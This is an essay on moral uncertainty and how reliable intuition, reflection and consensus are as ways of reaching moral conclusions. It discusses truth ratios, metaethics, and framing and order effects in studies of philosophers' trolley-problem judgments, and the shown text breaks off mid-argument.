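# Moral uncertainty and reliable ways of reaching moral conclusions

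## What is moral uncertainty, and what would count as a reliable answer?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles, rather than about the non-moral facts they apply to. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto at dinner and would enjoy both equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, which would leave her free to order either dish. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare does have value, which would make the risotto the better choice. She could know everything about how farmers produce foie gras and still be unsure which view is right.

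In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians argued about how to act under moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Bykvist (2017) wrote in *Moral uncertainty*, a survey article, that secular philosophers had only very recently begun to study the subject systematically.

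Most of that literature concerns how Jane should act while she is in doubt. An earlier question is how she could become less doubtful, with good reason. People who are unsure what is right mostly consult their intuitions, reason towards principles, or look to what other people believe. Asking whether these methods are reliable means asking whether they lead to the truth, and "the truth" needs a careful definition here.

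### Two doubts about one meal

In the example, Jane's doubt is purely moral, but most people who wonder about eating animals also have an empirical doubt. Suppose the dish is shrimp. Jane does not know whether a shrimp feels pain, a question biologists could in principle help her answer. She also does not know whether a shrimp's pain, if it has any, matters enough to make eating one wrong. Knutsson and Munthe, in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, count fish, crustaceans, snails and insects among the animals whose sentience (capacity to feel anything) is open to serious scientific doubt. The essay *Uncertainty and utilitarianism* also separates the two kinds of doubt, noting that someone with all the empirical facts could still be unsure about killing an animal for a small human benefit.

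Philosophers express such doubts as credences, which are degrees of belief given as probabilities from 0 to 1. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.5 that shrimp feel pain and a credence of 0.4 that eating them is wrong if they do. If she is certain that eating them is not wrong if they don't, her credence that eating shrimp is wrong is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Proof that shrimp feel pain would raise it only to 0.4. Raising it further would require evidence or arguments about the moral question of whether it is wrong to eat shrimp if they feel pain.

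The two doubts can be hard to separate. Whether a shrimp's reaction to injury amounts to suffering, for example, depends partly on its nerves and partly on which inner states are worth caring about.

Some philosophers distrust the idea of a credence in a moral claim. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli sets out the worry that basic moral claims are necessarily true or necessarily false, so their probability would seem to be 1 or 0. The easiest reply is that a credence describes a state of mind. A schoolchild can be 70 percent sure of the answer to a multiplication problem, although the answer could not have been otherwise. Sepielli accepts this reply but thinks it is incomplete, because guidance and blame depend on how well grounded the confidence is. A Nazi's great confidence in his moral outlook does not excuse what he did. Likewise, how much weight Jane's credence of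 0.4 deserves depends on how she reached it.

### Intuition, reflection and agreement

A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them without their having inferred it from other claims. When Jane pictures a farmer force-feeding a goose, it seems wrong to her to do that for the sake of a starter. It may seem to her, just as directly, that a goose matters less than a person. Consulting intuition means giving weight to such intuitions, though they don't all deserve the same weight. Philosophers give the most weight to considered judgments, which are the moral judgments of someone who is informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. Meat-eaters rarely meet the last condition, because they nearly always have something to gain. Jane meets it only because, by stipulation, she would enjoy the risotto just as much.

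In reflection, people start from judgments like these and look for principles that would explain them. Jane is sure that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun. If the dog's pain is what makes it wrong, the same principle covers the goose. She might answer that only creatures that can reason count, but that would exclude newborn babies, and she would rather give up the principle than accept that. She goes back and forth, dropping a principle in some cases and a judgment in others, until her principles and judgments agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. *Moral lottery* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes a wide version in which people consider everything they find plausible and work out what to keep. *Uncertainty and utilitarianism* lists coherence and simplicity as tests of a principle, alongside how well it explains particular judgments.

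Jane could also ask around, but the answers would depend heavily on whom she asked. In 2009 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors on a range of moral issues. *Young female philosophers must feel bad* (2010), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, reports that 60 percent of the ethics professors who replied rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors from other departments. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), the paper on the survey, lists the three groups as 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Women condemned regularly eating mammal meat more often than men did, by 55 percent to 37.

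PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a larger poll of philosophers from 2020, which used a slightly different question. In that poll, 48 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that it is permissible to eat both animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. Another 26 percent would permit only the animal products, and 18 percent would permit neither. Jane can therefore find a majority for whichever answer she likes, so she has to decide whose opinion counts before she defers to anyone.

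In practice, intuition, reflection and agreement with others overlap. Jane's intuition that geese matter less than people may come from her parents, in which case it is partly agreement with others that she has forgotten acquiring. When she reflects, she starts from her intuitions. The ethicists whose majority view impresses her have read one another's arguments. MacAskill and colleagues list vested interests, peers, culture, religion and upbringing among the sources of moral bias, and any of these could bias all three processes in the same direction.

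*The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* (Sinhababu 2022) compares processes by their truth ratio, the share of the beliefs a process produces that are true. The ratio runs from 0, where none are true, to 1, where all are. Visual perception has a high truth ratio and wishful thinking has a low one. The ratio also varies with conditions. Vision is more reliable in daylight than in the dark, and Jane's intuitions might likewise be more reliable when she is rested than when she is hungry.

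### What there is to be right about

A truth ratio makes sense only if moral beliefs can be true, and philosophers disagree about what would make them true. In the PhilPapers survey, 62 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism. Anti-realists also disagree with one another, and "tracking moral truth" means different things in different positions.

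A realist believes that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. If eating foie gras is wrong, it would be wrong even if nobody objected. A process tracks moral truth when it tends to produce beliefs that match such facts. This standard is demanding, because someone could be informed, consistent and in full agreement with everyone they respect, and still be mistaken. It also leaves unexplained why anyone's beliefs would match the facts. *Moral lottery* discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that realists must consider it lucky that natural causes pushed people towards roughly the right moral beliefs.

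For a constructivist, some standpoint or procedure determines what is morally true. In one version, moral truth is whatever follows from a person's own values; in another, it is what reasonable people would agree to. Jane can still make mistakes. If she values sparing creatures pain but has not noticed that this covers geese, her belief that foie gras is morally acceptable is false by her own values. Tracking the truth then means correctly working out what the standpoint implies. Truth ratios still apply, and reflection has a special role because, when done well enough, it partly determines what is true. If the truth depends on each person's own values, Jane and her neighbour could reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

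Expressivists think that moral judgments fundamentally express attitudes rather than describe anything. When Jane calls eating geese wrong, she expresses disapproval of it, somewhat as a cheer expresses support. Expressivism is a kind of non-cognitivism, on which moral judgments are desires or similar states, and Sinhababu grants that his own method may presuppose that it is false. Some expressivists still speak of moral truth, but they think that calling a moral claim true is roughly endorsing it. On that view, one person's estimate of another's truth ratio measures how far their attitudes agree. In *Metaethical Implications*, a later chapter of the same book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that moral uncertainty is a problem for non-cognitivists. One difficulty is that desires vary in strength, whereas moral judgments vary both in how confident a person is and in how wrong she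 thinks the act is. Jane can be nearly sure that eating geese is a minor wrong and faintly suspect that it is an atrocity. An expressivist can still ask whether Jane's attitudes fit together, and whether she would keep them if she knew more about geese.

An error theorist agrees with the realist that moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts, but thinks there are no such facts. On this view, "eating geese is wrong" and "feeding the hungry is a duty" are both false. Every process that produces moral beliefs has a truth ratio of 0, so it would be pointless to rank intuition against reflection by that measure. Jane still has to order something, and she can ask what she cares about, whether her aims conflict, and whether she would choose differently after visiting the farm.

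*Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, describes ways a person can be morally uncertain without assuming that there are independent moral facts. She can be unsure how to describe the values she already has, and an answer can be more or less faithful to them. She can be unsure whether she would keep her values if she knew more. The post's example is people who want to jail anyone who eats five-sided fruit, but change their minds when they learn that the fruit makes people happier and harms nobody. Or she can be torn between conflicting values, such as loyalty to a friend and the common good. One reader objected that such a conflict may just be an unfinished computation. The author replied that some conflicts might never resolve unless a person removed or rewrote part of her own mind.

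In *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, Lukas Gloor would replace the concept of moral uncertainty with others that he thinks are cleaner. One is uncertainty about a person's idealized values, meaning what she would value after reflection under specified ideal conditions. Another is having under-defined values. The difference matters for reliability because if Jane's values leave the moral standing of geese open, no process can discover her answer. She does not have one yet, so what looks like inquiry would be closer to deciding what she values.

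A realist can also use consistency and stability as evidence of whether a process is reliable. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so a process that keeps producing contradictions cannot produce a high proportion of true beliefs, whichever of the beliefs is false. Consistency and stability are much weaker evidence that a process is reliable, since a person can be consistent, steady and faithful to her deepest values while those values are bad.

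### Being right, being justified, and acting

Suppose moral realism is true and eating foie gras is wrong. If Jane decides the question by flipping a coin and it lands on "wrong", her conclusion is true but unjustified. If she reasons carefully from good evidence and concludes that eating it isn't wrong, she is mistaken, though she may well be justified. She can also conclude correctly, and with excellent grounds, that eating it is wrong and still order it.

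That last possibility is the reason to study conduct separately from belief. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* covers both what respondents said they did and what they approved of on eight issues, including vegetarianism, voting and giving to charity. What Jane ought to do while she remains unsure is a separate question. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalists, think her moral doubts don't affect what she ought to do, which depends only on the true moral principles and her beliefs or evidence about non-moral matters. Even if they are right, she would need a way to find out what the true principles are.

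Justification is harder to separate from reliability. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, while their opponents want the believer to have grounds she can recognise as grounds. Sinhababu designed his use of truth ratios to be acceptable to both sides. The dispute matters for intuition because intuitionists think some moral beliefs are justified without any inference. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* examines Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against them, which infers from bias and disagreement that many moral beliefs are false. On his argument, Jane's moral beliefs are unjustified if she has no reason to think they are reliably formed, and if she does have a reason, their justification seems to depend on it, and so on an inference. An intuitionist can reply that needing to answer a doubt about a belief is different from needing a foundation for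 it, but the argument makes it difficult for Jane to rely on how obvious a claim feels.

Feeling certain is poor evidence in other fields as well. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who claimed to be 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time, and they expect moral confidence to be inflated too. Nobody can confirm this directly by counting right and wrong moral judgments, because fundamental moral truths hold necessarily and there is no agreed list of correct answers.

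## How can reliability be measured when the moral truth is in dispute?

An examiner would need to know which moral claims are true to measure what share of Jane's moral judgments are true, and anyone who knew that could simply tell her. Psychologists can still learn a lot about how people arrive at their moral judgments, and some researchers have hoped to use this to show which judgments deserve trust.

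Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argued that the better attempts of this kind depend on a moral premise. He was criticizing an argument by the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Greene and his colleagues had scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas about a runaway trolley. Most people think the driver may steer the trolley away from five workmen and towards one, but that someone on a footbridge may not push a large stranger onto the tracks to stop it, although that too would kill one person and save five. Greene proposed that emotional processes produce the refusal to push, while slower, less emotional thinking produces the approval of steering. He and Singer concluded that people should distrust the refusal because it responds to how close and physical the killing is, which they considered morally irrelevant.

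Brain scans can't show that closeness makes no moral difference. Berker points out that once Greene and Singer have that premise, they no longer need the scans, because a judgment that responds to something irrelevant is suspect whichever part of the brain produced it. If they drop the premise, they are left with something like "emotions are unreliable", which he thinks is a bad argument. Their opponents might also bring their own moral premise, that adding up lives ignores the separateness of persons, and then the approval of steering looks like the mistake. Greene has published notes on Berker's article and a 2014 paper on why neuroscience does matter for ethics.

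Jane would face the same problem. Suppose a psychologist showed her that she sympathises more with animals that have large eyes. She could conclude that her sympathy misleads her about geese and shrimp only if she also believed that eye size doesn't affect how much an animal's pain matters. She surely believes that, but it is a moral belief too, and to rely on it she would have to trust whatever process gave it to her.

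### What counts as one process?

Sinhababu thinks Jane can reach a moral conclusion from psychology without any moral premise. She would identify the process that produced her belief, estimate its truth ratio from non-moral evidence, and move her credence in the belief towards that ratio. This is ordinary induction, like trusting a fuel gauge because it has been right before.

Identifying the process that produced a belief is hard because every belief belongs to many kinds at once. In one of his examples, Rene sees that Elisabeth has sent him a letter. His belief came from vision, which mostly produces true beliefs. It also came from "seeing letters or thinking wishfully", an artificial category whose members are mostly wrong. Jane's belief that force-feeding geese is wrong might likewise be attributed to emotion, to sympathy with animals, or to sympathy with birds felt just before dinner.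 Each category could have a different truth ratio, so she could get almost any figure by choosing the category. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Sinhababu decides which cases count as the same process by combining proposals from James Beebe and Samuel Kampa. Together, they define a process as the broadest group of cases that share a causal structure and have a statistically predictable truth ratio. Chemists generalize from shared structure in a similar way. All samples of gold have the same atomic structure, so someone who has seen a few melt at 1,064 °C can expect the others to do so too. Seeing and wishing work by different mechanisms, so averaging their truth ratios doesn't predict how reliable either one is.

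Jack Lyons adds parameters, the conditions that affect how well a process works. For vision, they include brightness, distance and the size of the object. A single mathematical function should then give the truth ratio of vision at every setting of these parameters. There are as many processes as there are functions in the best fit to the cases. If people can recognise a frog at 20 metres by day but not by moonlight, we can also use the function to predict that they won't do better in total darkness.

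The method depends on the fact that these parameters do not include a belief's subject matter. Sinhababu imagines Ed, who has paid a company to freeze his head after death in the hope that a future society will revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investments and love, but says it has never misled him about frozen heads. His defence is absurd, because an unreliable process doesn't become trustworthy when applied to a new topic. A good record carries over too. Galileo could not independently check what his telescope showed him near Jupiter, and had only its record with objects on Earth. In 1676 Ole Rømer used a telescope to observe an eclipse of one of Jupiter's moons and estimated the speed of light to within 30 percent, centuries before a spacecraft could observe Jupiter up close. If records carry over between topics in this way, a process's record on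 non-moral questions could be evidence of its reliability on moral ones.

### Borrowing a non-moral record

People are bad at judging large numbers. When experimenters ask them to mark one million on a line from one thousand to one billion, they often put it halfway along, though it belongs about a thousandth of the way. Sinhababu suspects that the same weakness distorts moral judgments about large harms, and he cites an experiment about birds.

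For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl. A news story about birds dying in waste-oil ponds had suggested the scenario. The number of birds was 2,000 for one group, 20,000 for a second and 200,000 for a third, and each group gave between 281 and 288 usable answers. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The distributions of offers did not differ significantly between any two groups. (Sinhababu reports the means as medians and places the deaths in an oil spill, but neither error affects the pattern.) Psychologists call this failure to respond to size "scope insensitivity".

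Exxon paid for the study after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected officials to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage. The company stood to gain if the surveys did not work. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result.

The economists had the same difficulty as Jane's examiner. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle, who had worked on it, wrote that nobody can ever observe the true value of such things, so researchers have to infer accuracy from parallel experiments. The bird survey tested whether people offered more to save more birds. This check assumes that saving 200,000 birds is worth more than saving 2,000, which is a premise about value, though hardly anyone would dispute it. Sinhababu doesn't need that premise. On his account, the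 offers are suspect because the process behind them misjudges large numbers, whatever a bird is worth.

His argument works only if the same process produces both the number-line placements and the offers, and there is little evidence that it does. He infers this because people respond too weakly to increasing size in both cases, but the two patterns don't match very well. Someone who puts a million halfway between a thousand and a billion is spacing numbers by their logarithms, so that each tenfold increase covers the same distance. If people had scaled their offers that way, the group with 200,000 birds would have offered about 60 percent more than the group with 2,000, but it offered 10 percent more.

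The design of the survey probably explains part of the gap. Each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers see the alternatives side by side. Boyle cites later research in which people chose among options of different sizes and responded more to size. Jane may therefore be able to correct some of the error by thinking about both numbers at once. An offer of money also may not express a moral belief, since a person can think that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000 and still have only $80 to spare.

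Sinhababu also gives phenomenal introspection as an example of a process with a good record. People use it to notice what their experience is like, such as how loud a sound seems to them. Philosophers widely regard it as very reliable, and he notes that even Schwitzgebel, a rare sceptic about it, trusts it in cases like severe pain. Some ethicists think people learn that pleasure is good in the same way. Shelly Kagan wrote that the value of pleasure seems "virtually self-evident to anyone experiencing" it. If the belief does come from phenomenal introspection, it shares the excellent record of people's beliefs about loudness.

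Jane can notice that the risotto is pleasant and that she wants more. It is much less clear whether she notices that its pleasantness is good, in a sense that would give other people a reason to care about it. She might have inferred that or picked it up from her parents. Nobody denies that sounds seem loud or soft, but philosophers dispute whether goodness is a feature of pleasure that anyone could notice. Sinhababu grants that his psychological claims in both examples need more empirical support.

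Berker had already objected to arguments that infer unreliability in ethics from unreliability in other fields. An emotional shortcut might mislead people about probability and still serve them well in ethics. Anyone who calls it a sloppy shortcut to the moral truth must already have some idea of what the moral truth is. Some shortcuts are perfectly reliable, like adding up a number's digits to see whether it is divisible by three. Berker imagines the best case for neuroscience, in which a part of the brain that is active whenever people make an obvious logical error is also active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. If the intuition were that killing infants is wrong, this finding would not justify killing infants. If the intuition turned out to rest on the same confusion as the logical error, people should give it up because of that confusion, and the scan would only have helped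 them find it.

Ed could defend his belief that he will live again after having his head frozen in much the same way, since nobody has checked how reliable wishful thinking is on that topic either. But we understand the mechanism better in his case. He believes he will live again because he wants to, and wanting something is no guide to whether it will happen, whatever the topic. Knowing that judgments share a brain region is much less informative, because one region may do several jobs. For most moral judgments, what psychologists know is more like this evidence from brain scans than like what we know about Ed's belief.

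In general, Sinhababu expects moral and non-moral beliefs to share processes, because philosophers with very different views of ethics all say they do. Michael Huemer, a realist, thinks that people grasp moral truths through the same rational intuition they use in mathematics. The error theorist John Mackie thought that people project their feelings onto actions, much as someone disgusted by a fungus thinks of it as foul in itself. Anyone who proposed a special moral faculty would also have to explain why psychologists have found no other trace of it. These points make shared processes plausible, but Huemer and Mackie name different ones, and only psychologists could find out which of them, if either, Jane is using.

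Even when the same process does operate on both kinds of question, its record on one can be misleading about the other. Sinhababu discusses one hypothesis on which the tendency that lets people detect other humans also makes them believe in divine agents. Someone who knew only how well this tendency works with humans would conclude that gods probably exist. Sinhababu presumes that this conclusion is false and accepts that his method would recommend it. He replies that induction sometimes fails, but people who bet against it do worse.

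### Counting contradictions

The other way to estimate a truth ratio is to look for contradictions, which an examiner can find without knowing who is right. Suppose 100 people consult their gut feelings about whether it is wrong to eat geese, and 70 conclude that it is while 30 conclude that it isn't. The truth ratio of gut feeling on this question is then 0.7 if eating geese is wrong and 0.3 if it isn't. With a 50-50 split, the ratio would be 0.5 either way, which is no better than chance.

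If a share *p* of people accept a claim and the rest reject it, the truth ratio is either *p* or 1 − *p*, so the smaller figure is its lower limit and the larger its upper limit. When people choose among three or more incompatible answers, the ratio can be zero, since all the answers may be wrong. For instance, if a process leads people to many incompatible religions, at most one of them can be true.

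Contradictions can be evidence that a process is unreliable, but their absence doesn't show that it is reliable. If all 100 people agree, the truth ratio is either 1 or 0, and an examiner can't tell which from the test. One dissenting friend hardly changes the ratio, regardless of how much her dissent should affect Jane's own confidence. Disagreement has to be widespread to show that a process is unreliable, and Sinhababu thinks that in ethics it is. He would count the beliefs of every culture in history, including the many in which people thought genocide was permissible or even obligatory. He also lists disagreements about slavery, punishment, sexual behaviour and the treatment of animals.

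An examiner who counts these disagreements has to assume that people are disagreeing about the same thing. If moral truth depends on each person's own values, they may not be disagreeing at all. The examiner also has to assume that the same process produced both answers, but perhaps the 70 consulted their feelings while the 30 repeated what their parents had told them.

The disagreement must also be moral. Two people who disagree about eating shrimp may differ only over whether shrimp feel pain, in which case the error lies in how they formed their views about shrimp pain. But not every dispute with a factual side should be set aside. Sinhababu points out that people have often adopted false beliefs about the mental capacities of women or ethnic minorities to defend a moral conviction that these groups deserved less. An examiner would need to know whether the factual belief or the moral conviction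 came first.

The generality problem returns here. Suppose that people disagree about sexual morality because different practices disgust them. Sinhababu asks whether the unreliable process is disgust at sexual practices, disgust in general, or emotion as a whole, and leaves the answer to further research. The answer matters because he holds that if a process is unreliable, even the beliefs it produces that nobody disputes are unreliable. Hindus may never have denied the virgin birth of Christ, but he thinks Christians should stop believing in it if their belief comes from the same process that gave Hindus the beliefs Christians reject. Similarly, Jane's conviction that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun may come from emotion. If it does, and emotion as a whole is unreliable, she should doubt that conviction even though almost everyone shares it.

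That conclusion is hasty. People disagree about colours at dusk, but nobody infers from this that colour vision is poor at noon, when people agree. Sinhababu himself treats a truth ratio as dependent on conditions, so Jane needs the ratio for the conditions in which she formed her belief, not an average over all of history. However, she can't just assume that conditions are good wherever people agree, which would be a version of Ed's defence. She would have to name a condition that people can recognise independently of whether they agree, such as knowing the facts or having nothing to gain, and show that people disagree less when they meet it.

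### From truth ratios to hedonism

If Jane learns that the process behind a belief has a truth ratio of 0.1, and she has no other evidence, her credence in that belief should drop to about 0.1. If she has other evidence, she has to combine it with the truth ratio. Sinhababu illustrates this with an urn that holds 99 red marbles and one green one, in a room so dim that a person gets colours right only 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 draws, Jane would expect 10 green marbles, nine of which would look green, and 990 red ones, 99 of which would also look green, assuming she mistakes red for green as often as green for red. Only nine of the 108 marbles that looked green would be green, so when a marble looks green, her credence that it is green should be about 0.08 rather than 0.9.

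He ends with a hypothetical case in which scientists find that fundamental moral beliefs come from just two processes. Phenomenal introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad. Emotional reaction produces all the rest, and leads people with different temperaments to contradict one another. Jane should then be confident in the first belief and doubt the others, which he thinks would make her a hedonist, someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, though readers who dislike it can treat it as an illustration of the method.

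Even if scientists found all that, hedonism wouldn't follow from the truth ratios. A process that splits people evenly has a truth ratio of 0.5, so it should pull Jane's credence towards 0.5, not 0. Suppose there are five other candidates for being good in themselves, such as knowledge and friendship, and she gives each an independent credence of 0.5. The probability that all five fail is 0.5^5, or about 0.03, so her credence that something besides pleasure is good in itself should be about 0.97. Sinhababu could reply that a claim with no reliable support deserves a low credence from the start. That may be sensible, but it is a further assumption about where credences should begin, and counting true and false beliefs wouldn't establish it.

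### Tests that claim less

An examiner could also use moral premises, but only ones that practically everybody accepts. Hardly anyone thinks that an act becomes wrong because a survey asks about it second instead of first. In framing experiments, psychologists vary details like this and check whether people's answers change. If they do, the process that produced the answers is responding to something irrelevant. Berker's complaint is much weaker here because the premise is not in dispute.

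The experimenter still has to be sure that people are responding to that factor and not to something that accompanies it. Berker thinks the argument about the trolleys fails here. He agrees that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters in itself whether a killer uses bare hands or acts from a distance, but he doubts that this difference is what makes people refuse to push. In a case devised by Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path, and someone can save them by pushing it round, which will crush a bystander. This act is also close and physical, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. There is less room for doubt when the factor is the order of two questions, because the experimenter can change the order without changing a word of either question.

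When someone's answer reverses because a case is reworded, at least one of the two answers must be false, even if we don't know which. Such reversals therefore set an upper limit on the truth ratio, the share of answers that are true. Suppose 100 people judge the same case in two wordings and 20 of them change their answer. At least 20 of the 200 answers must be false, so the truth ratio over both wordings is at most 0.9. This calculation assumes only that the two wordings describe the same case.

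A retest assumes even less. The examiner asks the same people the same question some weeks later and applies the same arithmetic, without needing a view about which factors matter. The retest does assume that nobody has learned anything relevant in between. If Jane visits a goose farm in the meantime and changes her mind, she may have corrected a mistake. Asking again sooner gives her less time to learn, but makes her more likely to remember her first answer and repeat it.

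Neither test can catch a consistent mistake. Someone whose parents taught her that geese don't matter will probably say so in March and again in June, however the psychologist words the question.

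## How stable are moral intuitions?

Some philosophers think Jane can trust an intuition without testing it first. Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, she is justified in believing it unless she has a reason to doubt it. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, follows Huemer in distinguishing how things seem from what a person believes. He compares an intuition to the way a twig in water can look bent to someone who doesn't believe it is. Jane might likewise persuade herself that geese don't matter and find that force-feeding one still seems wrong.

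The main argument for Huemer's principle is that people have nothing to start from except how things seem to them. If Jane had to prove that her eyes were reliable before believing them, she would have to use her eyes or her other senses. Moral arguments also depend on how things seem. Someone who tells her that force-feeding is wrong because it hurts the goose relies on her finding it obvious that hurting an animal counts against an act. Critics of intuition, such as Greene and Singer, rely on how things seem too. They dismissed the refusal to push a stranger off a footbridge on the premise that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which people accept because it seems true.

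Huemer's principle makes it easy for a moral belief to be justified. Killoren imagines a man who has the intuition that slavery is permissible. On Huemer's principle, he is justified in believing this until he has a reason to doubt it. Much therefore depends on what counts as a reason for doubt, and an obvious candidate is evidence that people's intuitions change with the wording of a question.

### Changing the words and the order

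In the 1990s the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill tested the effect of wording on the trolley problem. Half of their participants read that throwing the switch would result in one innocent person's death and doing nothing would result in five deaths. The other half read that throwing the switch would save the five and doing nothing would save the one. The outcomes were identical, but people agreed more with throwing the switch when the wording was about saving people rather than about deaths. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of such experiments, the effects were quite large in both samples, which had 361 and 60 people.

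Other experimenters keep the wording fixed and change the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia this way. In one pair of cases, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer their own vest to that person. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that 38 percent of the ethicists with doctorates rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the snatching came first, but only 17 percent did when the failure to help came first. Among people outside academia, the figures were 44 and 33 percent.

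Across all the cases, the order of presentation affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, but it had little effect in some cases. For example, participants compared people who had behaved identically but had different luck, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. The order changed the share of participants who judged them equally by 8 percentage points in one set and 4 in another.

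The order of the cases also affected what the philosophers said about general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing the stranger is worse than throwing the switch. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers who first saw cases of killing as a side effect endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who first saw cases of killing as a means. They seem to have adjusted their view of the principle to match the verdicts they had just given.

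A person who changes her answer after seeing another case may have learned something from it. Someone new to trolley problems could decide, after thinking about the footbridge case, that she had been too quick to approve of flipping the switch. This explanation is less likely for philosophers, who had presumably known both cases for years, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not yet asked them whether they already knew the cases.

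### Asking experts to think harder

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch version of the trolley problem and one of two other cases. In one, the agent pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, and in the other, the agent pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

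People who saw the switch case first gave throwing the switch an average rating of 3.2, or slightly good, while people who saw it second gave it 4.2, or slightly bad. That difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.62. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ratings of the push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2 (*d* = 0.18). As a result, 45 percent of people rated the push and the switch the same when the push came first, but only 24 percent did when the switch came first.

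The participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the original version of this problem in 1981, and the new study paired it with a similar problem about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79 percent when they read about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

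Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases. They were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others). But wording and order affected them as much as they affected the others.

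Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. The share of them who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26 percent to 56 percent when the switch case came second, compared with a rise from 42 percent to 52 percent among the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance, and the study could have missed a modest benefit of expertise. It had a better chance of detecting a difference between philosophers and other academics, but found no statistically significant one.

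Forty percent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study, but the order of the cases affected them no less than the rest. So Jane can't assume her intuitions are stable just because they feel stable. In *Sensitive to Reasons*, Cecchini (2022) concluded that there was too little evidence that people can use their confidence to tell which of their moral intuitions are reliable.

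Two of the findings are open to doubt. The order of the cases no longer affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which 59 percent did in one order and 62 percent in the other. The disease problem may also be ambiguous. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", so it could be rational to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the ones they would have given under the opposite wording, as though the first problem still influenced them.

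### How many people changed their answers?

Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against intuitionism. He claimed that wording and order affect moral intuitions in many circumstances, that the intuitions are unreliable in those circumstances, and that people ought to know this. On his view, someone who ought to know that an intuition is unreliable is justified in holding it only if she can also infer it from something else she believes. Jane would therefore need independent confirmation before relying on her feeling that force-feeding geese is wrong. In effect, he argued that everyone now has the reason for doubt that Huemer's principle allows for.

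Demaree-Cotton objects that an effect can be real without being likely to change any particular person's answer. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron that used a story about Nick, who lies about a defect in his car to sell it to Kathy. Participants judged versions of the story in which the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the strangers came first, 88 percent judged the lie worse between friends than between strangers, and when the friends came first, 66 percent did. From this 22-point gap, she infers that 78 percent of people would have given the same answer in either order. She made the same calculation for the other studies she could find and got an average of about 80 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if its probability of error is as high as 0.45, and the remaining 20 percent is well below that.

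However, the gap between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of an act under one wording, and 40 of 100 similar people approve under another. These totals could arise if 20 people in every hundred would switch from approving to disapproving and nobody would switch the other way. They could also arise if everyone would switch, with the 60 who approved under the first wording disapproving under the second, and the 40 who disapproved approving.

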